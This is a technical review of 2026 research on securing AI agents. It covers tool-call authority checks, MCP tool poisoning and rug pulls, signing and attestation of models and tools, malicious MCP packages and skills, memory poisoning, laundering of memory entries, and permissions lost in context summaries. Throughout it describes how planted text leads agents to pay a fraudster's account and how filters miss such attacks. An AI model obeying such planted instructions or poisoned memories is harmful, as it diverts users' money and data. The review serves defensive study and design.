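Several systems from 2026 focus their checks on the moment just before a tool runs. *PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) argues that this is the last point where a system can compare the user's request, the exact arguments and their origins and still stop the action. Earlier checks have less information. For example, a mail tool's code may look the same whether its written instructions tell the model to use a fixed template or to copy a password into the message.

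PACE looks up each argument of a proposed call among the values it has already seen and records each argument's origin separately. One of its two checks treats the agent's history as a network and tests whether the call could let untrusted or secret data reach an unsafe effect. If so, it looks for the lowest-weight set of links to cut, which usually means blocking the call or letting it through. The other check compares the call's effects with the authority in the user's request, such as the purpose, the permitted resources and a budget. In the invoice example, PACE would trace the number ending in 9127 to the email, and the user's request would not cover a payment to that number.

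Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three families of models. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14 more. It lowered ordinary performance by at most three points, whereas FIDES lowered it by 34. But the version they tested could restore a call that the first check had blocked, and could rewrite a call without checking it again. Their proofs apply only to a stricter version, which they did not test, so nobody knows yet how much that version would lower ordinary performance.

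In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) also checks arguments individually, and credits the idea to PACT, an earlier, similarly named system. He adds that correct arguments are not enough. In his scheme, a payment needs authority for each sensitive field, for the exact effect, and for the act of paying now, and all three must refer to the same action. An untrusted document may supply a value for one field if trusted code has validated the value for that field, but the document gains no influence over other fields. For example, an account number from a checked invoice could fill in the account field without approving the payment.

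Requiring current authority for each action prevents a kind of loss that labels on arguments would not. Suppose the assistant has correctly paid €450 to the account ending in 4403, then receives a second email saying that the transfer failed and asking it to try again. Every argument of the repeated payment would be correct and trusted, but the supplier would be paid twice. Santos-Grueiro's gate issues a single-use permission, so the second attempt would need new authority from the user. In 400 test episodes with coding agents, he observed no unauthorised action, and the agents safely completed 231 of the tasks.

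Researchers have had little time to test these systems against adaptive attacks, which broke most of the defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried in 2025. Li and colleagues ran a small adaptive search against PACE, and none of 30 attempts to exceed the user's authority succeeded. Even if the true success rate were 10%, all 30 attempts would fail about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so the test rules out only fairly high rates.

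Rewording the email works well against trained models but gains little against a check that uses only labels. An attacker would do better to look for an unlabeled data source, a tool without a policy or a bug in the interpreter. Garby and colleagues found CaMeL's leaks by reading its code, and AgentDojo's fixed attacks would probably never have exposed them.

It is unclear whether any company runs such a system at scale. Microsoft has published the code for FIDES with a tutorial, but the evidence for all these designs comes from benchmarks, simulations and small live tests. To adopt one, a company would have to label its data sources and write a policy for every tool that can do damage. That is manageable for an assistant that only pays invoices, where the rule "pay only accounts on the supplier list" covers most of what matters. An assistant that also reads the web, answers email and edits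 documents needs many more rules, and to write each one, the company has to anticipate what users will legitimately ask for.

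## Signing models, tools and skills before an agent uses them, from 2024

A company can write a sensible policy for a tool only if it knows what the tool does. That was easy when its own programmers wrote all the tools. An assistant may now load a payment tool from a bank, a mail tool from a software company and a PDF reader published last week under a pseudonym. The model gets its information about what each tool does from the publisher's description.

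The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, made this kind of mixing easy. It is a common format for connecting agents to tools, so a publisher can write a tool once and any compatible agent can use it.

### Hosts, clients and servers

In MCP, the host is the application the user runs, and it includes the harness. A server is a program that offers tools and can also offer data to read and reusable prompts. The host runs a separate client for each server to manage the connection. In the invoice example, the assistant might have one client for the mail server, one for the company's supplier list and one for the bank.

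The client begins by requesting a list of the server's tools. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments, plus some optional fields. The bank's server might return this:

```
name:         make_payment
description:  Pay a supplier from the company's account.
inputSchema:  amount (number), account (text)
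```

The host copies the tool's definition into the model's input, because the model otherwise has no information that the tool exists or when to use it. If the model outputs a call to make a payment, the client sends that call to the server.

Some servers run on a remote machine and others on the user's computer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved agents on their staff's machines, quotes documentation warning that a local server "runs with your user account permissions". A local PDF reader can therefore open any file the user can. A software project can also list its own servers in a configuration file, and the study's detector misses these servers because it reads only the files in the user's profile.

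A skill is simpler than a server. It is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires it. The instructions are meant to steer the model, so someone writing a harmful skill doesn't need to disguise them as something else.

### Poisoned descriptions and changed tools

A tool's description reaches the model even if the model never uses the tool. If the description of the PDF reader ends with a remark about which account to use for supplier payments, the model reads it next to the definition of make_payment and may follow it when filling in the account number. Researchers call this tool poisoning. Sharif (2026) notes in *MCPS* that research demonstrations have used altered descriptions to make agents take actions nobody intended.

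Tool poisoning gets around some of CaMeL's protection. CaMeL keeps emails away from the model that writes the plan, but that model has to read the tool definitions. If a poisoned definition caused the model to write the account ending in 9127 directly into the plan, the interpreter would probably label the number as trusted, as it did the €450 that the model copied from the user's request.

A tool can also change after the user has approved it, since the specification allows a server's set of tools to change over time. A server that supports change notifications should send one to any client that has subscribed, but the rules for tools do not require the host to ask the user for approval again. A publisher could offer a harmless PDF reader for six months and then add the remark about payments. Security researchers call this a rug pull. The publisher could also keep the definition and change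 only the code behind it, and the client would receive no sign of the change.

The main safeguard in the Model Context Protocol specification is human review. There "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny a tool call, and clients should show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that implementers may depart from for a good reason. A confirmation screen would show the account ending in 9127, but this helps only if the user remembers that the supplier's account ends in 4403.

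### Access rules in the July 2026 specification

MCP has detailed rules on who may call a server. The current rules are in the version dated 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) bases them on OAuth, the standard for access tokens.

The assistant's client first contacts the bank's server without a token. The server rejects the request and points to a document that names its authorization server, the service that issues tokens for it. The user logs in there through a browser and approves access. The authorization server returns a one-time code, which the client exchanges for a token.

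The client has to name the server it wants the token for, and a server must reject any token issued for a different one and must not pass tokens on. Without these rules, whoever runs the supplier-list server could take the assistant's token and try it at the bank.

A client that deals with many authorization servers might also send one server's code to another by mistake, and a malicious server could try to cause this. The new version requires the client to record which authorization server it expects a response from and to compare this with the issuer named in the response. However, authorization servers are only advised ("SHOULD") to include their name for now. If a server omits its name and has never advertised that it would include it, the client proceeds without the check.

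The authorization server must also identify the application making each request. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends that a client with no previous relationship to the server identify itself by a web address. The application's publisher hosts a short document there with the application's name and the addresses where codes may be sent. In the Model Context Protocol proposal behind this scheme, trust "flows from the client's domain".

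This works less well for desktop applications, which usually receive their codes at a local address on the user's computer. Other programs on that computer can also listen at a local address, so a malicious program could present the genuine assistant's web address as its own, and the user would see a familiar name on the approval page. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal, the scheme cannot prevent this impersonation by itself.

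The July version of Model Context Protocol also changed routing. It is stateless, so every request carries all the protocol information needed to handle it and any copy of a server can answer. The tool's name now appears in a header outside the body of the request, where a company's gateway can read it and route or block the call. Someone could write "read_balance" in the header and "make_payment" in the body, so the protocol requires any server that processes the body to reject a request in which the two differ. A gateway that doesn't read the body depends on the server behind it to make this check.

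A server that keeps data between calls, such as a half-finished batch of payments, now returns an identifier, called a handle, that the model passes back later. For servers that check who is calling, the specification describes a handle as "a name, not a capability", so the server should check the caller's rights each time. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) warns that a handle accepted without this check would become "a magic token with unlimited power".

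Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that none of these access rules are new to OAuth and that the July version mainly clarifies how to apply them. The rules are sound, but the July specification still leaves authorization optional, and servers that communicate with the host as local programs are supposed to get their credentials from their environment instead. Sharif cites a TapAuth scan, done before the July specification, which found that 41% of 518 MCP servers in production had no authentication.

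The specification does not include signatures for tool definitions, server code, tool calls or results. Over the internet, ordinary web encryption protects messages in transit and identifies the server's domain, but it does not verify who wrote a tool or whether the definition is the one the user approved. In the invoice case, the assistant can hold a valid token for the right bank, identify itself correctly and send matching headers, and still pay the account ending in 9127 because of a remark in the PDF reader's description.

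### Signing files

Some of the methods software publishers use to sign their releases now cover AI models. A model is a set of files, mostly numbers called weights, that can take up hundreds of gigabytes. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its Model Signing software. It hashes every file, lists the names and hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Anyone who downloads the model can hash the files again to see which, if any, have changed.

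The same method works for a skill, because a skill is also a folder of files. It doesn't suit a skill that an agent writes for itself, because that skill has no outside publisher to vouch for it.

A private key is hard to protect for years, and anyone who steals it can sign anything. Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a fresh key to that account for about ten minutes. The publisher signs the manifest and discards the key. A transparency log records the signature, so people can later confirm that it was made within those ten minutes. They can also check the log for signatures the account's owner never made, which would suggest that someone had broken into the account.

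A signed manifest shows that the files have not changed since the publisher signed them, but the publisher's own systems may have been compromised before that. SLSA, a set of graded requirements for building software, covers this earlier stage. Its lowest build level requires a record of how the publisher produced the files. The second requires a hosted build service to sign the record, and the third requires that service to protect its signing key from the people whose software it builds. These records use the in-toto format, in which an attestation contains a subject, identified by its hash, and a statement about that subject, such as which source code went into a server or the result of a test.

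### A release gate for models

Test attestations make it possible to automate a promotion rule for models. Suppose the company wants to replace the small quarantined model that reads amounts and account numbers out of emails. Its release gate, a program that controls which version goes into use, could require two tests. The finance team signs off on accuracy, and the security team signs off on resistance to planted instructions. If *h* is the hash of the model's manifest, the gate releases the model only if, for every required test *t*, it finds a validly signed attestation *a* with

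subject(*a*) = *h*, test(*a*) = *t*, result(*a*) = pass, signer(*a*) ∈ authorised(*t*).

The condition on the subject ties each attestation to one exact version of the model. If an engineer retrains the model after the tests to make it better at reading scanned invoices, the files change, and so does *h*. The old attestations are still genuine, but they refer to a different model, so the gate blocks the new one. The condition on the signer is needed because, if the engineer's own account could sign for the security team, passing the gate would show only that the engineer wanted to release the model. In security theory terms, passing the gate is an endorsement.

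The gate can't check whether a test was any good. Suppose the security team tries 500 emails with planted instructions and the model follows none of them. A model that follows the instructions in 0.6% of such emails would still pass about one time in twenty (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), even before attackers adapt. A hidden behaviour planted in the training data would also go undetected unless the test happened to trigger it.

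The hash covers the model's files but not the system prompt, the harness or the tool definitions, all of which affect what the model does. A model that passed its tests with three tools could fail them after someone adds a PDF reader. A careful company would therefore include the hashes of these parts in the test attestation and rerun the tests when any of them changes. A company that uses a model through a provider's online service can't hash the model at all, because it never receives the files.

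### Signing a tool's definition

Sharif proposes adding signatures to MCP itself. His specification, MCPS, is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and which has no formal standing as a standard. A tool's author puts the tool's definition into a fixed format, hashes it and signs it. The fixed format is necessary because one programming language may write a number as "1" and another as "1.0", which would give different hashes.

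The first time a client encounters a tool, it stores the tool's hash. If the hash differs on a later connection, the client can warn the user, reject the tool or accept the change. The draft recommends a warning at lower levels of trust and rejection at higher ones. A server that signs its own credentials always counts as unverified. To reach the higher levels, its operator must have an outside authority confirm that it controls its domain. The highest level also requires the authority to audit its security.

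This would catch the publisher who adds a remark to the PDF reader's description after six months, but not one who included the remark from the start and signed it, since the client would store the hash of the poisoned version. As Sharif says, a signature proves who wrote a tool but doesn't prove that the tool is safe.

The hash also covers only the tool's name, description and input schema and the author's domain, although the draft's summary refers to the full tool object. It leaves out the annotations, which are optional notes on how a tool behaves, so a server could change these without changing the hash. MCP clients are already not supposed to trust annotations from untrusted servers, but signing them would at least have made later changes visible.

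MCPS would need revision to work with the current protocol. It negotiates its settings during an opening handshake, which the protocol's July version removed, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The March version of the MCPS draft was due to expire on 14 September 2026.

### Binding an agent to its tools

Ziling Zhou's *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) addresses agents that gain capabilities after they are certified. Suppose a company certifies an agent to write and test code, and the agent then adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Under existing schemes, its certificate remains valid because its identity has not changed, although it can now do much more.

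Zhou puts a hash of the complete tool set into the certificate. The hash covers each tool's identifier, version, content hash and permissions. A service grants access only if

hash(tools in use now) = hash(tools in the certificate).

When the agent adds the browser, the two hashes differ and the agent loses its access until a person or organisation approves the new set. The hash excludes conversations and memories, so the agent can keep working with new information without a new certificate.

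For open-source tools, the content hash covers the source code. Zhou can't do this for closed-source tools and instead hashes their public details, namely the name, version and interface. The two proposals therefore detect different changes:

| What happens | Sharif: stored hash of each definition | Zhou: hash of the tool set in the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher rewrites a description | Detected | Detected if the description is in open source code; may be missed in a closed-source tool |
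| The publisher changes the code but not the definition | Missed | Detected for open-source tools only |
| The agent gains a new tool | The client stores its hash as a new entry | Detected |
| The tool was harmful from the start | Missed | Missed |

Zhou tested the system on chains of 5 to 20 agents that made real model calls. It detected all seven of Zhou's own attack scenarios as they happened, raised no false alarms, and added less than 0.02% to the running time. The comparison of hashes depends on an accurate list of tools. If the agent's harness supplies that list, an attacker who controls the harness can supply the old one.

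The greater burden is the time people spend approving changes. A company whose agents use 120 tools, each of which changes twice a year, would have 240 changes to approve, or about one every working day, and most would be harmless corrections. Sharif's warnings would be about as frequent, and employees would soon start approving them unread. Showing the reviewer exactly which words had changed would help, because a new sentence about payments is easy to spot in a PDF reader.

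### Counting tools and servers

These proposals would have to work in a very large and loosely organised market. *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (2025) counted more than 8,000 open-source servers in one public directory in August 2025. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released the July specification, it reported almost half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits. Automated systems download the same software repeatedly, so this figure does not show how many people use the kits.

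The largest census is *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools from servers published on GitHub and on Smithery, a marketplace for MCP servers, between November 2024 and February 2026. Software sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something. Stein estimated use from download figures, which were available for 3,854 servers with 42,498 tools, about a quarter of the total.

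Tools that change things rose from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months. Software development accounted for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads, so paying invoices is still a small part of the market. Stein nevertheless describes financial transactions as a fast-growing area with high stakes. The share of new servers written with AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Download figures don't show whether anyone called the tools, and the census doesn't cover servers that companies keep private.

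Stein did not record how many tools or servers were signed, and TapAuth's scan of 518 servers measured authentication rather than signing. A useful count would also record whether clients check the signatures, because a signature offers no protection unless it is checked.

The census shows why it is hard to require signatures from the company behind a service. Someone published an unofficial Google Calendar server on GitHub in December 2024, several months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own calendar tools. Users who wanted the feature early had to trust a stranger, whose signature would have identified the publisher but would not have been Google's.

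### Two malicious releases

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an unofficial server package that let agents send email through the Postmark service, had begun to copy every message to an outside address. Its first fifteen versions had worked as described, but the sixteenth added one line of code that put a hidden recipient on each email. An assistant using it to write to the supplier would have sent a copy to the attacker, and the user would have seen nothing unusual.

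Postmark had not published the package, so a rule that accepted only servers signed by Postmark would have kept it out from the beginning, along with every other unofficial server. A signature from the package's actual developer would have been valid on the sixteenth version as well as the first fifteen, and would only have identified him. The new line was in the code, so it would have changed Zhou's hash of the source code and the hash of the package itself, but not Sharif's stored hash. A company that had pinned the fifteenth version and reviewed updates before installing them would have had a chance to see the line, although a hurried reviewer might well have approved it.

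In the other case, in February 2026, Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the open-source assistant OpenClaw, and reported that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign. Many looked like ordinary utilities, but their instructions required the user to first install another program, which stole passwords and other data.

Signatures would have done little to stop this. The skills were harmful from their first version, so there was no earlier, harmless one to compare them with. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, so a signature would have led back to an account that the attacker could abandon. Signatures might have helped with the cleanup, because the marketplace could have withdrawn everything signed by the same account at once. To prevent the harm, the marketplace would have had to read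 the skills before publication, or the assistant would have had to run them without access to passwords.

Honest publishers also release unsafe software. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, reports several critical vulnerabilities and data leaks in systems that use MCP. A signature on a vulnerable server is still valid and identifies the right publisher. Signing is mainly useful later, when the publisher releases a corrected version and users need to know it is genuine.

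Combining trustworthy servers can still be dangerous. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project described risk as "a property of the session, not of any single server", because users routinely combine tools from several publishers. A mail server, a supplier list and a bank server may each come signed from a reputable company, but when an assistant uses them together, a line in an email can influence a payment even though no publisher did anything wrong. The post discusses a suggestion that tools state whether they read private data, receive untrusted content or can send data out, and that the harness never allow all three capabilities in a session that has already taken in untrusted text. This depends on publishers describing their tools honestly, though a signature would at least show who had made a false statement.

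## Rules for promoting content into an agent's trusted memory, from 2024

Even if all of an assistant's tools carry valid signatures, the assistant can save a fraudster's account number from an email to its trusted records and use it for every later invoice. If the supplier bills €450 a month and nobody notices for a year, that email costs €5,400. Unlike an ordinary injection, which has to be in the model's input each time it does harm, a saved one keeps working until someone finds and deletes it.

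A language model retains nothing between sessions, so the harness keeps the agent's long-term memory in files or a database. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of memory. Factual memory holds statements, such as a supplier's account number. Experience memory records what the agent did and how it turned out. Procedural memory holds skills, which are instructions the agent writes for itself so it can repeat a task. Many companies also keep a shared knowledge base, a collection of documents that several agents search.

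Most systems look for the right entry by comparing meanings. Software turns each entry and each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieves the entries whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The harness puts those entries into the model's input, typically with no record of who first wrote them.

AgentPoison, published in 2024 by Zhaorun Chen and colleagues, was an early attack on agent memory. The attacker plants malicious examples in the memory and searches for a trigger phrase that moves any request containing it close to them in the embedding space. A very small number of examples was enough, but the attacker needed direct access to the memory, which a stranger sending invoices doesn't have. In MINJA, a later attack, the attacker doesn't need that access and instead talks to the agent as a user would, leading it to save the malicious records itself.

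*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes GhostWriter, an attack that needs only an email. It targets assistants that automatically read incoming mail and turn it into memories. In one example, the attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague has a new address, and the assistant later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four models, the agents stored about 98% of the planted entries, and about 60% later influenced what the agent did. The high storage rate is less surprising given that agents of this kind tend to save nearly everything.

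### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which an agent writes to its memory. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember something. It may apply a standing rule in its system prompt, such as "save relevant information". It may summarise a conversation that has grown too long (compaction) and keep the summary. And it may turn a task it has just completed into a skill.

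In the first channel, the instruction determines what the agent saves. In the other three, the model selects what to save, and a line from an email can affect that selection even if it contains no request to remember anything.

Their benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 attacks of six kinds. The researchers ran them on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, using the model GPT-OSS-120B for both. They first checked whether the agent had stored the false entry, then started a new session with a related request and checked whether the entry changed what the agent did. The "used" columns count only the attacks the agent stored.

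| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used | Hermes: stored | Hermes: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit command to save something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| A command that waits for a common reply from the user | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A claim repeated until the summary keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A false fact that looks worth saving | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
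| An invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A harmful step in a task that becomes a skill | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% |

The false fact is the closest match to the invoice fraud. Multiplying the two rates puts its chance of succeeding from start to finish at about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes.

The agents used the same model, so the difference comes from their harnesses. Hermes saves to memory more readily than OpenClaw and compacts its memory at a low threshold of 2,200 characters. It also copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw must call a search tool to retrieve an entry. In Hermes, text from an email, which has the lowest rank in the instruction hierarchy, can therefore reappear in the system prompt, which has the highest rank.

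These rates could differ with other models. In the email, chat and web tests, the researchers also placed the attack text beside the user's request in a block labelled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool.

### Screening the content

The simplest promotion rule is to inspect each entry before saving it and reject anything that looks malicious. Dash and colleagues tested four existing defences against prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its filter, caught 67.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. CommandSans caught 52.3% of attacks but wrongly flagged 45% of harmless texts.

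PromptArmor caught 84.4% of attacks with some visible sign of manipulation, such as a command, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary information. Retraining or adapting the filters for memory attacks helped little. PIGuard's detection rate rose from 38.3% to 47.7%, while PromptArmor's fell to 61.6%.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, used attacks with no command at all. One planted conversation states that the user has 15 Spotify playlists, when the true number is 20. The screening system under test, part of Karunanidhi's own open-source memory product Aegis, catches 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in its strongest configuration. It refused none of the 360 false entries. It did wrongly flag 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained words typical of attacks. (The paper's abstract gives 1.5%, but that figure belongs to a version without the language-model stage.)

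This failure has little to do with the quality of the filter. "The supplier's account ends in 9127" has the same form as the true sentence about 4403, so a filter that checks only the sentence cannot determine which is true. A filter could compare the number with the supplier list, but the protection would then come from the list.

Torres and colleagues propose a defence called AM-Sentry. Its policy restricts what the agent saves, at one of three levels of strictness, and an optional second check removes suspicious entries when the agent retrieves them. They report that AM-Sentry greatly reduces GhostWriter's success while barely reducing the agent's usefulness. The retrieval check looks for hidden directives, so it would be much less likely to catch an entry that only contains a false account number.

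### Ranking by source

Another approach saves everything but prefers entries from trusted sources when the agent looks something up. A simple version gives each entry

score = (1 − *w*) × similarity + *w* × trust,

where *w* is the weight on trust. Suppose the assistant searches for the supplier's account. The old entry, 4403, has a similarity of 0.60 and a trust of 1. The fraudster has worded his email to match the question, so his entry, 9127, has a similarity of 0.85, but its trust is 0.

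The fraudster's entry wins 0.765 to 0.64 at *w* = 0.1 but loses 0.595 to 0.72 at *w* = 0.3. The order changes at *w* = 0.2, so any higher weight stops this attack.

If the supplier really has changed banks and the untrusted entry is an honest notice with the new number, the scores are the same, so at *w* = 0.3 the assistant pays the closed account. A weight could separate the two cases only if honest untrusted entries matched the question better than the attacker's, but the attacker can write his entry to match the question just as well.

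Karunanidhi measured both sides of this problem on 120 questions about long chat histories. Three false entries per question, about 1.2% of the stored text, cut the share of correct answers from 85.0% to 30.0%. The product's default trust weight of 0.15 raised that to 31.7%, which is no detectable improvement. With a weight of 0.60 on similarity, and a difference of 0.7 between the trust scores of the user's own conversations and untrusted text, the default could overcome a similarity gap of at most

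0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175.

The false entries led by 0.32. Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 increased the limit to 0.544, and the share of correct answers rose to 47.5%.

Karunanidhi then removed the false entries and marked the true answers as untrusted instead. The system answered 85.8% of the questions correctly without the trust weighting and 4.2% with it, because the weighted search retrieved no entries that contained an answer. In 96% of cases the model replied that it didn't know, which is better than naming the wrong account. An attacker could still exploit this by getting useful information stored through an untrusted channel, so that the agent would never find it.

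A third test mixed the false entries with a much larger amount of harmless untrusted text. The higher trust weight raised accuracy from 31.7% to 70.0%. This result makes the method look better than it is, because the harmless untrusted text contained no answers and removing it only reduced distraction.

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the weight with a quota, so that untrusted entries may fill only a fixed share of the search results. Nobody has tested this yet. With a quota, the assistant would probably retrieve both entries 4403 and 9127. The model could still choose the wrong one, but the harness could at least show the user that they conflict.

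### Approval by a second person

A company can also have someone approve each entry. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for shared knowledge bases. The paper's lead author works at PromptOwl, a software company. Every document is either a draft or published, and agents can read only published ones. In the governed mode, each new version needs approval from a reviewer who didn't write it.

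ContextNest keeps the old versions and links them with hashes. In outline, version *n* gets the value

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, content, author, time, *n*).

If someone alters an old version or its author's name, that version's hash no longer matches, and neither do any later hashes. As with a transparency log, somebody has to keep a recent hash outside the store. Otherwise, an intruder who can rewrite the whole store could recompute the hashes unnoticed.

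ContextNest also records which version of a document an agent read. Sulpovar and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that approves a vendor under an old risk policy because the search returned an archived version that was still in the index. No attacker is involved, and the text is genuine. In a test of 30 questions designed to cause this mistake, answers were acceptable 97% of the time with ContextNest's selection, compared with 90–93% with an ordinary keyword search. ContextNest also used about a third as many input tokens. The test did not cover poisoned documents.

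The protection is limited because the default mode is ungoverned, so new documents become available to agents immediately, without review. Sulpovar and colleagues also exclude cases where a reviewer approves misinformation. A colleague reviewing a note with the number 9127 has no better evidence than the assistant did unless she phones the supplier. That kind of check is reasonable for a company policy that changes twice a year, but hardly for an assistant that saves notes after every email.

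### Authority fixed when the entry is written

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways an attacker can launder a memory entry. In the first, the assistant summarises the attacker's email in its own words, and the summary looks like the assistant's own knowledge. In the second, a trusted tool repeats the attacker's text. For example, the assistant might copy the number 9127 from the email into the company's contact database and read it back a week later as a database record. In the third, the attacker repeats the number in several emails and on a web page, so that the sources seem to confirm one another.

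In Louck's system, TMA-NM, a monitor outside the model labels every entry as it is written, based on the channel it came through: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. Anything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted, even if the agent rewords it. A trusted tool's output is also untrusted if any of the tool's inputs were. This applies Biba's minimum rule across sessions, whereas CaMeL and FIDES track labels within a single task.

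When the assistant proposes a payment, the monitor checks whether untrusted memory supplied the account number. If so, it blocks the payment unless at least two independent trusted sources confirm the number or the user approves that exact payment. The approval works once, for one tool, account and amount, so nobody can switch the account after the user has agreed.

Louck proves three theorems about a simplified model of this process:

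1. A check that relies on an entry's wording, or on a recorded link to its source that rewriting can erase, lets some attacks through. The attacker needs only to have the agent save untrusted text, paraphrase it and act on the paraphrase.
2. If the monitor doesn't fix the origin when the entry is written, the system can reach an unsafe state.
3. If it does fix the origin, and requires independent confirmation or the user's approval, the system never reaches one.

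All three theorems concern a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming sources. For the third theorem, a program checked all 3,270 states that the model can reach. Louck extends this result towards memories of any size with an argument that is partly machine-checked and partly done by hand. The second theorem shows only that this design fails without origin labels, so a quite different design might still work without them.

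The guarantee also assumes that the monitor always identifies the channel correctly, that the attacker cannot forge a label or break the cryptography, and that the user's approvals come from the user. These assumptions are reasonable for a bank's authenticated service but harder to meet for an accounting database that employees filled in by copying from emails before the monitor was installed.

Louck then tested five approaches on eight models, with direct attacks and with attacks that used the laundering routes. The figures are the share of attacks that led to the harmful action:

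| Approach | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing each entry's source | 0% | 47% |
| Labels within one session only | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

The fourth row is meant to represent CaMeL and FIDES, but the comparison is rather unfair to them. Louck's version treats everything in long-term memory as clean, because those systems were designed for single sessions. A version that saved its labels with the entries would presumably do much better, so the row mainly shows the effect of losing labels between sessions.

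Louck also varied the blocking threshold of a language-model judge that scored entries for maliciousness. The judge stopped every laundered attack only at thresholds that also blocked every legitimate action. At thresholds that let every legitimate action through, at least 25.9% of the attacks succeeded.

TMA-NM authorised every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. Actions based on unconfirmed outside information always needed the user's approval. Louck leaves open how often a real company would have two independent sources available. In a separate test, removing the confirmation rule cut the share of tasks completed from 96% to 77%.

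TMA-NM controls actions but not answers, so if the user asks for the supplier's account number, the assistant may still reply with 9127. Louck recommends that the assistant also show where the number came from, which helps if the user reads it. But if she then types "pay €450 to the account ending in 9127", the number is labeled as trusted because she supplied it, even though it originally came from an untrusted source.

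### Confirmations that copy one another

The reliability of a rule that requires *k* confirmations depends on how independent the sources are. Suppose each of three sources has a 5% chance of holding a false account number, and that sources which are wrong all hold the same false number. If the sources are independent, the chance that all three confirm the false number is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If two of them copy from the third, the chance is still 5%, because the copies add no evidence.

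In practice, nobody may know whether the sources copy. If *c* is the chance that they all do, then

P(all confirm a false number) = *c* × 0.05 + (1 − *c*) × 0.05ᵏ.

With *c* = 10% and *k* = 3, this comes to about 0.5%, roughly 40 times the figure for independent sources. Asking ten sources instead of three barely changes it, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared origin. Checking where the sources get their data is therefore more useful than adding another source.

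This could easily happen with an invoice. The fraudster writes to the company's purchasing department, which updates the supplier list. The accounting system imports the list every night, and a payment service imports it from the accounting system. By the end of the week, three reputable databases all list 9127.

Louck's rule counts two sources as independent only if they have different cryptographic identities, belong to separately administered organisations or systems, and share no upstream data. In a test on three models, an attacker who controlled one trusted source never succeeded against a threshold of two sources. An attacker who controlled two sources with a shared origin succeeded 67% of the time if the monitor counted them separately, and never if it counted them as one. An attacker who controlled two independent sources also succeeded 67% of the time, and raising the threshold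 to three stopped these attacks.

The monitor can discount a shared origin only if somebody has recorded it. Louck acknowledges that hidden dependencies remain a risk and suggests that sources could attest to where their data comes from.

### Permissions that pass through a summary

When a conversation approaches the model's length limit, the harness replaces earlier messages with a summary written by a model. This compaction can change an agent's permissions as well as its facts. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines Progent, a system that uses the user's request to write a policy listing the permitted actions and blocks everything else. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that the researchers recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the harness inserted the summary as a user message, so Progent would treat it as the user's own words.

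In one experiment, a user stated whom to pay, and the agent then read an attacker's notice that gave a different account as plain fact. The user later asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent worked from a leading model's summary, its policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. The policy never allowed that payment when Progent worked from the user's actual messages.

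Progent's decisions depended heavily on the summary's position. In 30 banking tests with a smaller model, a summary in the user's slot led Progent to grant new permissions in 21 cases, and 16 of the policies named the attacker's account. When the researchers supplied the same summaries as tool results, none of the 28 policies they tested changed.

A summary can also lose a limit, such as which account a payment should go to, and the new policy may then allow payments to anyone. Of 410 banking policies written from summaries that had dropped the attacker's account, 78 would still have permitted the transfer to him. The researchers then ran the agent under 80 policies of this kind, from banking and office tasks, and it completed the attacker's action 26 times after rereading the poisoned text.

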